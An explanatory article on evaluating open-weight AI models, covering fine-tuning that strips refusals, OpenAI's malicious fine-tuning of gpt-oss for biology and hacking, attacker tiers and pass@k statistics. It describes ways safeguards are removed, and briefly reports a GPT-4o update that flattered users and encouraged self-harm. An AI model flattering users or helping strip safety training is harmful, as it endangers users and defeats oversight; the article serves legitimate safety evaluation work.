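# Safety evaluation of open-weight AI models: adversarial fine-tuning, external review and published responses

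## What changes when a model's weights are released

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Examples include Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. People often call these models "open source", though most of their developers keep the training data and training code private. The developer of a hosted model keeps the weights on computers it controls, and users reach the model through a website or a programming interface (an API). Before releasing either kind of model, a careful developer tries to assess how much it could help someone do serious harm. This is harder for open-weight models because the developer has only one chance to act on the findings, and the version it tests may differ from the one an attacker uses.

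### How a model comes to refuse

A language model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers it uses to compute a probability for each word, or piece of a word, that might come next in a text. The largest model in Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) has 405 billion weights, and Meta's engineers split them across sixteen graphics processors on two machines to run it. The model's knowledge, its reasoning ability and which requests it refuses all depend on these same weights, and the file contains no separate set of rules.

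Training sets those numbers in stages. In pre-training, the longest stage, the developer adjusts the weights until the model predicts text well across a very large collection of documents. The model gains most of its knowledge this way, but it still has no settled habit of following or declining instructions. The developer adds those habits afterwards, mostly by two methods.

The simpler one is supervised fine-tuning. The developer collects example conversations, each with the answer it would like to see, and changes the weights so that those answers become more probable. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write the procedure as

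$$\min_{\Delta\theta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p\,(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\ \theta + \Delta\theta)$$

Here θ stands for the existing weights and Δθ for the change to them. Each of the *m* examples has a system prompt *s* (standing instructions to the model), a user's message *u* and a target answer *a*. The procedure searches for the Δθ that makes the target answers most likely.

In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers rather than learning from target answers. A person or a program scores them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. When the scores come from people's preferences between answers, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

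Refusal training applies these methods to harmful requests, either by making a refusal the target answer or by rewarding the model for refusing. The formula is the same whatever *a* contains, so anyone who holds the weights can replace the refusal with a harmful answer and use the same procedure to train the model to comply.

A refusal test measures a model's willingness to comply with harmful requests by sending it such requests and counting how often it complies, while dangerous-capability evaluations are meant to measure its ability. In biology, evaluators mostly use indirect tasks, such as finding the mistake in a laboratory protocol or supplying the practical know-how that published papers leave out, and compare the model's score with that of human experts. In cybersecurity, they use capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must break into a deliberately vulnerable program, and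 cyber ranges, emulated networks where it has to chain many steps together. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, used tasks of all these kinds when OpenAI retrained gpt-oss for harm before releasing it. A third design, the uplift study, gives some people the model and others only the internet, and compares how far each group gets.

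### Hosted and downloaded models

Users can reach a hosted model only through its developer. The developer can log requests and look for patterns of abuse, ask customers who they are, run separate classifiers that block harmful questions or answers, and close accounts. In October 2026, the CBS News article *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* discussed the disclosure that somebody had used Anthropic's model Claude in ways that could support work on biological weapons. Anthropic was able to ban accounts because it hosts its models.

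A company that hosts a model can also withdraw it after release. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o in April 2025. After the update was released, outside evaluators found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. OpenAI can't do the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which users were downloading more than three million times a month when the paper was written. A developer can remove an open-weight model from a hosting site, which makes it harder to find, but copies that people have already downloaded still work. If the developer publishes a corrected version, only users who choose to install it get the correction.

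External filters also offer little protection against deliberate misuse once a model's weights are released. With Llama 3, Meta released Llama Guard 3, a smaller model that checks prompts and answers against a list of hazard categories. In Meta's tests on English prompts, filtering both prompts and answers cut the rate of policy-violating answers by 86% and roughly doubled the rate at which the system refused harmless requests. The filter is useful to a company building a customer service product, but a person who wants the violating answers can leave it out, which Casper and colleagues note is trivial for anyone with the weights. Users can also avoid monitoring, since a model running on a private machine need not send any data to its developer.

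This leaves the safeguards inside the weights, which fine-tuning can alter. Researchers do not yet know whether developers can build safeguards that survive fine-tuning, a property known as tamper resistance.

Some hosts sell fine-tuning as a service, so the contrast between hosted and downloaded models is not absolute. Customers upload examples, and the host trains a private copy of the model without giving them the weights. Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's service to remove most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals with ten examples, for less than 20 cents, and OpenAI's screening of training data did not stop them. A host can still screen uploads more strictly or mix its own safety examples into every customer's data, but nobody can impose these measures on a person training a downloaded model at home. When Qi and colleagues added 100 safety examples to 100 harmful ones, the fine-tuned model gave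 fully harmful answers to 23.0% of test requests, compared with 91.8% without the safety examples and 1.8% before any fine-tuning.

Releasing the weights changes what an evaluator needs to test. A hosted model has known filters and a known operator, so the developer can reasonably evaluate it as users will encounter it. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) say that developers of open weights must reason about "a distribution of possible downstream model variants". In the notation above, a test of the released model measures θ, but the developer needs to estimate the worst θ + Δθ that an attacker would have the resources to produce, with any tools the attacker would add to it.

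### What a refusal score leaves out

Qi and colleagues measured how fine-tuning changed Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open-weight model that Meta had trained to refuse harmful requests. They gave it 330 such requests, thirty for each of eleven uses that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibit, and had GPT-4 grade each answer's harmfulness from 1 to 5. The released version received a 5, the worst grade, on 0.3% of the requests. After the researchers fine-tuned it on 100 other harmful requests paired with harmful answers, the figure was 80.0%. When they instead used ten examples, which took five updates to the weights, the figure was 50.0%.

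An evaluator who tested only the released version would have correctly reported a nearly perfect score, but that score would have been of little use to anyone deciding whether to publish the weights.

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards even when the user has no harmful purpose. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the same model for one pass over Alpaca, a widely used set of ordinary instructions and helpful answers, and the share of harmful responses rose from 0.3% to 16.1%. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, it rose from 5.5% to 31.8%. Dolly, a second harmless dataset, had a similar but smaller effect on both models. The researchers suggest two possible reasons: the model may partly forget its safety training as it learns something else, or training for helpfulness may conflict with training for caution. Either way, some modified versions in circulation will be less guarded than the original even though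 nobody intended it. Casper and colleagues also count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

These results are from 2023, on models that are now far behind, and they measure only compliance. GPT-4 judged whether an answer broke the rules, not whether it would work, and a small model that agrees to help with a weapon may produce nonsense. The evaluator therefore has to remove the refusals and then test what the model can do. Testing ability on the released version can underestimate it. On one long-form biology test, the released gpt-oss scored zero, where human experts score about 20%, and Wallace and colleagues attributed the zero to refusals.

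### How developers reported safety before 2025

In 2025 Wallace and colleagues wrote that recent open-weight releases had estimated possible harm by reporting how often a model refuses unsafe prompts. They cited Google's Gemma report and Meta's Llama 3 report, both from 2024, and wrote that this approach has "one key flaw", which is that it studies only the released version of the model. Their criticism of testing only that version holds up well, but their description of what the two companies measured is slightly oversimplified.

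Meta's safety evaluation focused on refusals. Its main results are a violation rate, the share of prompts that the model answers against policy, and a false refusal rate, the share of harmless prompts that it refuses. The second rate is needed because a model that refused every prompt would have a violation rate of zero. The benchmarks were internal, and Meta acknowledged that outsiders could not reproduce the figures. Its red team, the staff and specialists who tried to provoke bad behaviour, concentrated on attacks made through prompts.

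But Meta also ran two uplift studies. In one, 62 volunteers from Meta, half of them experienced in offensive security, attempted one hacking challenge with only the internet and a second with the internet and Llama 3 405B. In the other, teams of two spent six hours planning a fictitious chemical or biological attack, some with the model and some without, and specialists graded the plans. Neither study found significant uplift. Unlike refusal rates, these results are evidence of how much the model can help an attacker. In the second study, Meta gave the model web search, a library of scientific papers and the means to run code, but its account doesn't mention retraining the model to remove refusals, which a determined attacker would try first.

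Google's *Gemma* (Mesnard, Hardin and colleagues, 2024) reports safety benchmarks for toxicity, social bias and truthfulness, but none for weapons or hacking. It mentions internal red teaming without giving figures. The authors acknowledged that they could not prevent bad actors from fine-tuning Gemma for malicious ends, that an open model lacks the filtering available behind an API, that the release was irreversible, and that no established framework existed for evaluating such models. They released it because they judged that larger systems were already accessible and that Gemma would add a negligible amount to the overall risk. That was probably right for a small model in early 2024, but the judgement depended on which other systems were available, and the benchmark scores did little to support it.

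Google states in the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) that the model undergoes the same safety evaluations as its Gemini models, which it hosts. This may well reassure a user who runs Gemma 4 unmodified. But Tse and colleagues warn against reusing evaluations designed for closed models in this way, because such tests can rely on controls that a downloaded model no longer has.

### What openness is worth

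Releasing a model's weights also has considerable benefits. A hospital or ministry can run an open-weight model on its own computers without sending sensitive records elsewhere. Developers can adapt one to a language or profession that large companies neglect, for a small fraction of what it would cost to train a model from scratch. Tse and colleagues add that open weights spread the power to build and govern AI beyond a few rich firms and countries (Z.AI itself publishes open weights). Open models can also help defenders. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, used them to investigate the break-in it suffered in July 2026, according to CBS News. The same month, more than 70 companies signed a letter defending open weights.

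Releasing a model's weights also has a safety benefit, because it allows more outside scrutiny. Some research on how models work inside requires the weights, which an API does not provide. Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek R1 with making independent safety research possible on a model near the frontier. Qi and colleagues could set every detail of the training with Llama-2, but the only training setting OpenAI let them control with GPT-3.5 Turbo was the number of passes over the data. Much of what is publicly known about the weakness of refusal training comes from people who could download a model and try to get past its safeguards.

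Outside scrutiny of an open-weight model mostly comes after release, when the developer can no longer withdraw the weights. Any testing meant to inform the release decision has to happen earlier, inside the company or with its permission, and the public learns only what the developer chooses to disclose. Anyone judging such a release therefore needs to ask whether the developer attacked its own model as a capable adversary would, whether outsiders reviewed its methods, and whether the public can see how the developer responded to their advice.

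## The attacker a fine-tuning test should simulate

An evaluator who retrains a model to find out what an attacker could do with it must first decide which attacker to imitate. A well-funded laboratory and a hobbyist with one graphics card would turn the same weights into very different models, so an evaluator who imitates the hobbyist learns almost nothing about what the laboratory could do.

### What an attacker needs

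An attacker's strength depends on expertise, compute, data, training infrastructure and time, and plenty of one does not always make up for a lack of another.

An attacker needs expertise to choose a method and its settings. Casper and colleagues point out that even a standard fine-tuning attack can vary in its learning rate (how far each update moves the weights), its length and its algorithm, and that the choice of training examples strongly affects the result. An attacker who chooses badly may get a model that no longer refuses but also reasons worse. Compute is the easiest resource to count, in GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for one hour). Data means examples or tasks from the field in question and a reliable way to grade the model's answers. Infrastructure is the software that spreads training over many processors and, for reinforcement learning, the environment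 in which the model acts and receives its scores.

Attackers can rent some of the infrastructure they need for fine-tuning. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in July 2026, describes Tinker, a hosted service whose customers fine-tune models with their own data and training loops. Renting saves engineering work, but the host can monitor what its customers do.

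Casper and colleagues estimate that even when a safeguard withstands thousands of fine-tuning steps, an attacker may be able to run those steps in minutes for tens of dollars. An attacker can also download the weights today and retrain them in two years with methods that nobody had when the developer ran its tests. The developer, by contrast, works to a deadline. When OpenAI invited outside experts to comment on its tests of gpt-oss, it considered only suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days.

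Researchers know least about attackers' access to training data. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear whether obtaining this data is a meaningful obstacle. They also note that some researchers measure the size of an attack in tokens (pieces of text) and others in training steps, compute or effort, which makes it hard to compare one team's simulated attacker with another's.

### Removing refusals and adding capability

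An attacker may want to stop a model from refusing requests or make it better at something dangerous. Wallace and colleagues treat anti-refusal training and domain-specific capability training as separate kinds of malicious fine-tuning. The two require very different things of the attacker.

Anti-refusal training takes little data, as the ten-example attacks of 2023 showed, and OpenAI did it to gpt-oss without damaging the model's general abilities. Capability training requires material from the dangerous field. The attacker has to find or write hard problems, know the right answers, and usually teach the model to use tools such as a web browser or a terminal. Wallace and colleagues say that assembling some of their biology datasets took more expertise than a novice is likely to have.

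Capability training doesn't require bad intent. Much of what helps someone make a pathogen also helps them study one, so, as Wallace and colleagues acknowledge, fine-tuning a model for general science or security work could also give it dangerous abilities.

Some developers test only the removal of refusals. Before releasing its open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small, Thinking Machines fine-tuned versions of them to comply with harmful requests and ran its weapons and hacking evaluations. It found no new uplift, and the retrained versions remained comparable to existing open-weight models. But the company describes no further training in biology or hacking, so the result applies to an attacker who removes the refusals and relies on the models' existing abilities. It gives little assurance about a team that could also train the models on its own biological data.

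### Four kinds of actor

Tse and colleagues sort the people who might misuse a frontier open-weight model into four tiers. Ordinary users don't change the weights and rely on published jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's refusals) and other ready-made tools. Skilled developers work on a single machine with public software for fine-tuning and editing models, including LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. Professional teams can fine-tune the entire model and build it into an agent, a system that carries out long tasks using tools. Well-resourced actors have expertise, private data, money and computers comparable to those of a model developer.

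A model's size partly determines what each tier of attacker can do. Llama 3 405B needed sixteen processors to run, whereas gpt-oss-120b fits on one processor with 80 gigabytes of memory because OpenAI compressed most of its weights. Training a model takes more memory than running it, but more people can still train a smaller or more compressed one. Tse and colleagues expect well-resourced actors to pose most of the danger with the largest models.

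Tse and colleagues also argue that the interaction between the tiers matters more than any single tier, because a professional team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download. An evaluator who asks only whether ordinary users could retrain the model themselves will therefore miss the main way they get a retrained one.

There is good evidence that this happens with refusals. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) identified 11,598 of more than 700,000 language models on Hugging Face as uncensored, with an average of 15,461 downloads each. Only 7.91% of them had passed 10,000 downloads, so that group must account for at least 40% of the total downloads. The count of uncensored models is somewhat too high. The most downloaded entry, Mistral-7B-v0.1, with 20 million downloads, appears to be the French company Mistral's own base model rather than a copy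 with its refusals removed. Hugging Face had flagged only about one in six of the 11,598 as violating its content policy.

Modified models also spread through copying. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) reports 3,471 original uncensored repositories and 8,164 redistributions, more than two for each original, with a few users accounting for an outsized share of the activity. According to the same paper, Sokhansanj (2025) profiled 8,608 uncensored models and found that the top 5% of producers had made 60% of them. These figures concern models' willingness to comply with requests. They don't show how often people publish models with real added skill in a dangerous field, though Casper and colleagues mention variants fine-tuned specifically for malicious tasks.

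The interaction between tiers also helps explain OpenAI's test, which simulates an attacker who is an expert in machine learning. Under the company's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, a model reaches High capability in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Novices can't run large-scale reinforcement learning, but an expert could retrain the model for a novice to use. In cybersecurity, the same people might do both, because OpenAI expects most catastrophic harm to come from advanced groups that use AI to expand their operations.

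### OpenAI's attacker and what the money buys

Wallace and colleagues describe their adversary as having strong reinforcement learning infrastructure, knowledge of machine learning, the ability to collect data in the harmful domain, and a large compute budget, for example "7 figures USD in GPU hours". They assume this adversary lacks the expertise and compute to train a model of gpt-oss's level from scratch. Such an adversary is an unusually rich professional team in Tse and colleagues' scheme, one step below a well-resourced actor.

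At an assumed price of 2 dollars an hour for an H100, the Nvidia processor OpenAI used, the 1 million dollar budget buys 500,000 processor hours. A single machine with eight H100s would take about seven years to use them, so the simulated attacker has far more computing power than a skilled developer at home.

The assumption about training from scratch fits the figures less well. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million H100-hours.

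| Compute budget at 2 dollars per H100-hour | H100-hours | Share of the gpt-oss-120b training run |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 500,000 | 24% |
| $4.2 million | 2.1 million | 100% |
| $9.9 million | 4.95 million | 236% |

An attacker with 4.2 million dollars could pay for the run, and one near the top of the seven-figure range could pay for it twice, but one at the bottom could not pay for it at all. The conclusion does not depend much on the assumed price, since 2.1 million hours cost a seven-figure sum at any rate between about 48 cents and 4.76 dollars an hour. The smaller gpt-oss-20b took a little over a tenth of the hours, so its run would cost under about half a million dollars, which is below the attacker's minimum budget.

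Compute therefore can't justify the assumption across the whole range, so the justification has to be expertise. This is partly plausible. The 2.1 million hours cover one successful run and may not include the reinforcement learning that followed. They leave out failed experiments, staff, and the work of gathering and cleaning trillions of words of text. A team might well be good at retraining other people's models without any experience of building one. But OpenAI's imagined team already has strong infrastructure and can collect its own data, so the missing skill is fairly narrow, and a group with several million dollars could try to hire people who have it.

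The usual reason for leaving out stronger attackers is that they don't need the release. *Gradient Immunity* (2026), a study of a defence that locks a small part of a model's weights, tests only low-budget attackers on the ground that someone with substantially greater resources could train a separate harmful model. There is something to this, but the released weights can still help a group that could have trained its own model. Suppose a group has 8 million dollars for compute. If it trains its own equivalent of gpt-oss-120b, it has 3.8 million left for specialising the model in a dangerous field. If it downloads gpt-oss-120b, it can spend all 8 million on specialisation and avoids the risk that its own training run fails. The developer should either include such a group in its test or state that it has left it out.

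METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, was one of the outside reviewers of OpenAI's method. It asked the company to clarify its assumptions about the compute, expertise and data available to low-resource attackers. OpenAI added clarifying language but left cost estimates for later. Those estimates matter less if the strongest simulated attacker fails to reach a dangerous level, since weaker ones presumably fail too. But if it succeeds, the developer needs to know whether success costs five thousand dollars or five million, because that determines how many people could repeat it.

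### The worst-case argument

The purpose of choosing a strong attacker is to support a conclusion about all the others. Let *C* be a model's dangerous capability, measured with whatever tools the attacker adds, and let *T* be the threshold. As before, θ stands for the released weights and Δθ for a change to them. The argument is then

$$C(\theta+\Delta\theta_{a})\ \le\ C(\theta+\Delta\theta_{\mathrm{dev}})\ <\ T \quad \text{for every realistic attack } a$$

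The left-hand inequality is the strength premise, that the developer's attack gets at least as much out of the model as any realistic attacker would. The right-hand inequality is the threshold premise, that the model stays below the threshold even after the developer's attack. Together, these premises imply that no realistic attacker reaches the threshold, so any disagreement has to be about the premises or about which attackers count as realistic.

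OpenAI defends the strength premise mainly by citing its training methods. It used its most effective internal reinforcement learning techniques, and few attackers would have anything better. But the premise compares whole attacks, including the data, and an attacker with much better data might outperform a developer despite using weaker methods. Wallace and colleagues concede that their datasets were fairly small, with gaps in the skills they covered, and that their tools were basic.

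The threshold premise has its own weakness because *C* can't be observed directly. Most of OpenAI's evaluations are harmless stand-ins for steps in a harmful process, and the company used its judgement to decide from the scores and other evidence. A score just below the threshold leaves very little room for error in the tests, unlike one far below it.

Both premises also go out of date, because methods for using the weights improve after release while the weights stay the same. Casper and colleagues describe "capability overhangs", in which fairly simple changes, such as fine-tuning on a few examples or letting a model reason for longer, bring out considerably more ability than the developer advertised. In 2025 OpenAI used its o3 model to plant errors in laboratory protocols as training material for gpt-oss. An attacker in late 2026 can generate such material with much stronger models. This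 attacker would probably start from a newer open-weight model instead, but that is an argument about marginal risk (there are better models to misuse) rather than absolute risk (the model can't be made dangerous). A developer about to release the strongest open-weight model of its day also can't rely on that argument. Such a developer would do better to say how long it expects its finding to hold, and to require a wider margin below the threshold the longer that period is.

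Restoring filtered training data is a harder case for the strength premise, because it could defeat the argument on the day of release. OpenAI filtered hazardous material, especially on biosecurity, out of the pre-training data for gpt-oss, and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. An attacker could collect such documents and train the model on them. OpenAI examined this indirectly by comparing gpt-oss with o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability whose biology data it had not cut in the same way. After OpenAI trained both to stop refusing, they performed about equally well in biology. Wallace and colleagues conclude that additional pre-training on biology may not give attackers quick gains.

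This comparison is only weak evidence, because it concerns datasets that OpenAI had thinned out, and halving a dataset leaves plenty to learn from. It doesn't show what would happen if someone put back the documents that the filter had removed altogether, which Wallace and colleagues list among the ways an attacker might do better than they did. OpenAI was better placed than any attacker to test this directly, since it had built the filtered dataset. The test becomes more important as filters improve, because a model that a filter has kept ignorant of a subject has more to learn from the restored documents.

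In a footnote to its account of the review, METR raised the possibility that a biology start-up might extensively retrain gpt-oss and then release the new weights for others to use. METR noted that this was outside OpenAI's threat model, and that OpenAI had not asked it to judge what an actor with greater resources might do to the model's dual-use abilities, deliberately or by accident.

No one in this scenario needs to fit OpenAI's description of an attacker. The start-up means no harm and may have laboratory data that no malicious group could easily obtain. A skilled developer then removes the remaining refusals for very little money, and an ordinary user downloads the result. Each starts from the previous one's work, so their resources add up, but OpenAI applied the strength premise to a single attacker with one budget.

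Retraining and republishing open-weight models is common. In *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of Hugging Face downloads, models derived by supervised fine-tuning account for 21% of downloads and models given further pre-training for 16%. Wallace and colleagues count among existing uncensored models a version of DeepSeek R1 that the search company Perplexity retrained and published in 2025. These examples don't show that a biology company is about to release something dangerous. A start-up could also begin with a different open-weight model, and it should test its own release whichever model it chooses. But the original developer can't make it run those tests, and OpenAI defined its attacker narrowly enough to exclude this case and didn't measure what such retraining would produce. Its worst-case finding therefore covers a single well-funded attacker using the methods and data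 of mid-2025.

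## How OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss for harm before releasing it

Before publishing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models, as dangerous as it could. Wallace and colleagues call this malicious fine-tuning (MFT). They first trained the model to stop refusing harmful requests. They then trained one copy in biology, with a web browser, and another in hacking, with a terminal, and tested what each could do. OpenAI kept both copies inside the company.

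The scores from this experiment describe models from mid-2025, and developers have since released much stronger ones. The method is still useful because a developer can apply the same steps to any model before publishing its weights.

OpenAI did no special fine-tuning for AI self-improvement, the third category its Preparedness Framework tracks. A model reaches High capability in this category if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant. The ordinary training of gpt-oss had already included many software engineering and research problems, so OpenAI expected extra training to bring out little more. It tested the released model and a version without refusals, and judged that gpt-oss clearly fell short of High. On one test, which involves reproducing code changes made by OpenAI employees, the gpt-oss models scored two percentage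 points below o4-mini, according to the model card.

### Removing the refusals

OpenAI's researchers started from a nearly finished version of gpt-oss-120b. They gave it unsafe prompts and used reinforcement learning to reward answers that complied. After light tuning of the training settings, the refusal rate on unsafe prompts fell to nearly 0%. Scores on general tests such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, held steady, according to Wallace and colleagues. OpenAI had already made "helpful-only" versions like this one of other recent models, including ChatGPT agent.

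Supervised fine-tuning on a few harmful answers would probably have removed gpt-oss's refusals too, as it did with Llama-2 in 2023. But gpt-oss is a reasoning model. It writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and much of its ability depends on them. At the release, OpenAI reported that gpt-oss-120b scored 67.1% on GPQA Diamond at its lowest reasoning setting and 80.1% at its highest. Careless training might make the model compliant but also damage its reasoning. OpenAI therefore used the reinforcement learning system behind its o-series reasoning models, which it says adds capabilities while preserving the way a model reasons. It kept gpt-oss at the highest reasoning setting during training and testing.

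This stage had to come first. A model that refuses to answer biology questions can't be rewarded for answering them well, so later training would have had few good answers to reinforce.

### Training for biology

The researchers next trained the helpful-only model to answer biology questions using a web browser. In each attempt, the model could reason, search or open a page, read the results and reason again. Earlier work had found that browsing considerably raised scores on tests of biological risk. A browser can also supply facts that the weights lack, which makes it especially useful for a model whose developer has filtered its training data.

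Some of the training material was public, including LAB-Bench, a collection of questions about practical biology research. OpenAI had developed some with Gryphon Scientific, a firm experienced in work with dangerous biological agents. This expert material covered tacit knowledge, the know-how that scientists pick up in the laboratory. The researchers made the rest themselves. Their first experiments had shown that gpt-oss was furthest behind human experts at finding faults in laboratory protocols, so they had o3 insert errors into real protocols and trained gpt-oss to find them.

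This is probably the part of the biology procedure most worth copying. A developer who trains only on the data it already has may fail to improve the model's weakest skill, which may be the one limiting an attacker. Planted errors also suit reinforcement learning, because whoever planted the error knows the right answer. OpenAI added more protocol-debugging data after outside reviewers, including METR (2025), read an early draft of the method.

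### Results in biology

OpenAI measured the results on four internal biology tests. The long-form biorisk questions require written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. Another model marks the answers against detailed rubrics, and OpenAI checked that model's marking against a biosecurity expert's. The tacit knowledge test is multiple choice, with questions meant to be obscure to anyone who hasn't worked in the field or tried the procedure.

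The other two tests concern failed experiments. In ProtocolQA, a model receives a published laboratory protocol with a serious error and a description of the failed result, and must say how to fix the procedure. OpenAI rewrote 108 of the test's multiple-choice questions as short-answer questions, which are harder to guess. TroubleshootingBench, which OpenAI built for this study, uses protocols that nobody can look up. Scientists with doctorates wrote out more than 100 protocols they had used in the laboratory, and substantially changed any that came from a publication. OpenAI kept 52 and compared models with experts on one question for each.

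A model that can browse during a test can also search for the answers. On ProtocolQA, OpenAI blocked a list of websites, ran a classifier over the browsing records to flag possible cheating, and had people check every flagged case.

The main comparison was with o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had judged to be below High capability. OpenAI also tested three open-weight models from Chinese developers: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. The last two came out during the testing. The table gives the scores, in per cent, from an online summary of the paper by Wallace and colleagues. The summary leaves out the confidence intervals, so the figures are best read as approximate.

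| Model | Long-form biorisk | Tacit knowledge | ProtocolQA | TroubleshootingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, original | 0.0 | 68.0 | 26.5 | 23.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b, no refusals | 62.5 | 67.0 | 22.5 | 23.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b, no refusals, browser | 66.9 | 75.4 | 25.6 | 24.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b, no refusals, browser, biology data | 71.5 | 75.7 | 28.2 | 25.7 |
| o3, no refusals, browser | 72.0 | 76.9 | 39.2 | 32.2 |
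| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 74.4 | 68.7 | 23.8 | 18.4 |
| Kimi K2 | 66.6 | 74.6 | 15.4 | 18.3 |
| Qwen 3 Thinking | 76.8 | 67.8 | 22.1 | 16.7 |

The long-form score rose from 0 to 71.5. Removing refusals accounted for 62.5 of those points, because the original model could already answer these questions but declined to. It was already answering the questions on the other three tests, so removing refusals made little difference there. The full procedure raised scores by 7.7 points on tacit knowledge, 1.7 on ProtocolQA and 2.7 on TroubleshootingBench.

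The biology data on its own added 0.3 to 4.6 points, depending on the test. Its effect on the two protocol tests was small, even though the researchers had made training material specifically for that skill. The skill may be hard to teach with reinforcement learning, or the researchers may have had too little data, but it isn't possible to tell which from the scores.

Most of the small differences in the table could be due to chance. If each question is marked simply right or wrong, the choice of questions alone can move a score near 26% by about 12 points in either direction on a 52-question test, and a score near 28% by about 8 points on a 108-question test. Comparisons between models are less noisy because every model answered the same questions, but a gain of 2.7 points on TroubleshootingBench is still weak evidence of improvement. o3's leads of 11.0 and 6.5 points on the two protocol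 tests are more likely to be real.

In the model card, OpenAI names o3 as the highest scorer on tacit knowledge, but a lead of about one point on a noisy test is effectively a tie. Both models scored below OpenAI's human expert baselines on the two protocol tests.

Among the open-weight models, the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored highest on tacit knowledge and on both protocol tests, while Qwen 3 Thinking and DeepSeek R1-0528 did better on the long-form questions. Wallace and colleagues conclude that gpt-oss may marginally increase biological capabilities but does not substantially advance the frontier. The comparison is lopsided because the three competing models had no browser and no adversarial fine-tuning. According to the later web edition of OpenAI's model card, the company used jailbreak prompts to get long-form answers from those models.

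ProtocolQA is part of LAB-Bench, which also supplied some of the training material, so the training data may have included test questions. Any such overlap would tend to raise gpt-oss's score and therefore can't explain why the model scored below o3 and the experts.

### Training for hacking

For the hacking version, the researchers assembled 264 capture-the-flag challenges in cryptography, reverse engineering, web applications and other areas. Each challenge hides a short piece of text, called a flag, and a program can check whether the model has found it, which makes the challenges well suited to reinforcement learning. The model worked in a terminal inside a sealed-off software container with common security-testing tools installed. In each attempt, it alternated between reasoning, typing commands and reading the output.

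The researchers also gave the model a browser, which it could have used to find published solutions to these challenges. To prevent this, they had o3 search several times for websites that carried solutions or source code, and they blocked every site it found. They also blocked any page that contained a challenge's flag or name, except for a few names that were ordinary security terms. They saw no cases of the model using the browser to cheat.

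The training set included high-school and collegiate challenges, so OpenAI could not fairly test the version fine-tuned for hacking on those. That left the professional-level challenges and five cyber ranges. OpenAI rated four ranges as light in difficulty and one as medium. In the medium range, the model has to move between several machines behind an online shop. OpenAI ran each range in three forms: with only the goal and a login key, with a rough plan as a hint, and with part of the solution code.

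### Counting repeated attempts

OpenAI reports its capture-the-flag results as pass@12, meaning the chance that at least one of twelve attempts succeeds. More generally, pass@*k* is the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts. Evaluators usually estimate it by running a challenge *n* times, with *n* at least as large as *k*, and counting the number of successes, *c*:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

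The fraction is the share of all possible groups of *k* runs that contain no success. The evaluator calculates this for each challenge and averages the results.

OpenAI ran each challenge 16 times. Suppose that the model solved one of them in a single run out of the 16. There are 1,820 ways to choose twelve runs from 16, and 455 of them leave out the successful run, so

$$\text{pass@}12 = 1-\frac{455}{1820} = 75\%$$

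A challenge with one success counts as 75% solved, even though the success rate per attempt is only about 6%. It counts as 95% solved with two successes and 100% solved with five or more.

This is a reasonable way to score an attacker who can keep trying and can tell when an attempt has worked. A low score is also more reassuring, because the model has failed despite many chances. But the score is a very poor measure of reliability, since a model that succeeds in five runs out of 16 gets the same score as one that succeeds in all 16.

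The researchers calculated confidence intervals by redrawing the attempts for each challenge with replacement, so that the same run could come up more than once, and recalculating pass@12 each time. They report the 5th and 95th percentiles of the results as 95% confidence intervals, though these enclose only 90% of the redrawn scores. They also warn that the method can produce skewed intervals. In the worked example, for instance, twelve draws with replacement include the single successful run only 54% of the time, whereas the estimator gives a pass@12 of 75%. Redrawing attempts also leaves the set of challenges fixed, so the intervals don't account for chance in which challenges were chosen.

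### Why the hacking scores barely moved

The version of gpt-oss fine-tuned for hacking scored slightly higher than the original on professional challenges, but the difference was within the confidence intervals. It scored three percentage points below o3. On the cyber ranges, every model scored 0% without hints.

OpenAI's accounts differ on whether hints helped. The research paper limits the 0% result to runs without hints, but OpenAI says in the model card that no model solved any range, with or without hints. The difference matters somewhat because a model that succeeds when given a rough plan could be useful to someone who can write one.

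The measured success rate of zero is also imprecise, because OpenAI ran 30 trials for each evaluation. Thirty failures in a row rule out, with 95% confidence, only success rates above about 9.5% per attempt. At that rate, an attacker would have roughly a 70% chance of succeeding at least once in twelve tries. The true rate is unlikely to have been close to 9.5%, given that every model failed on all five ranges, but the trials can't show that it was zero.

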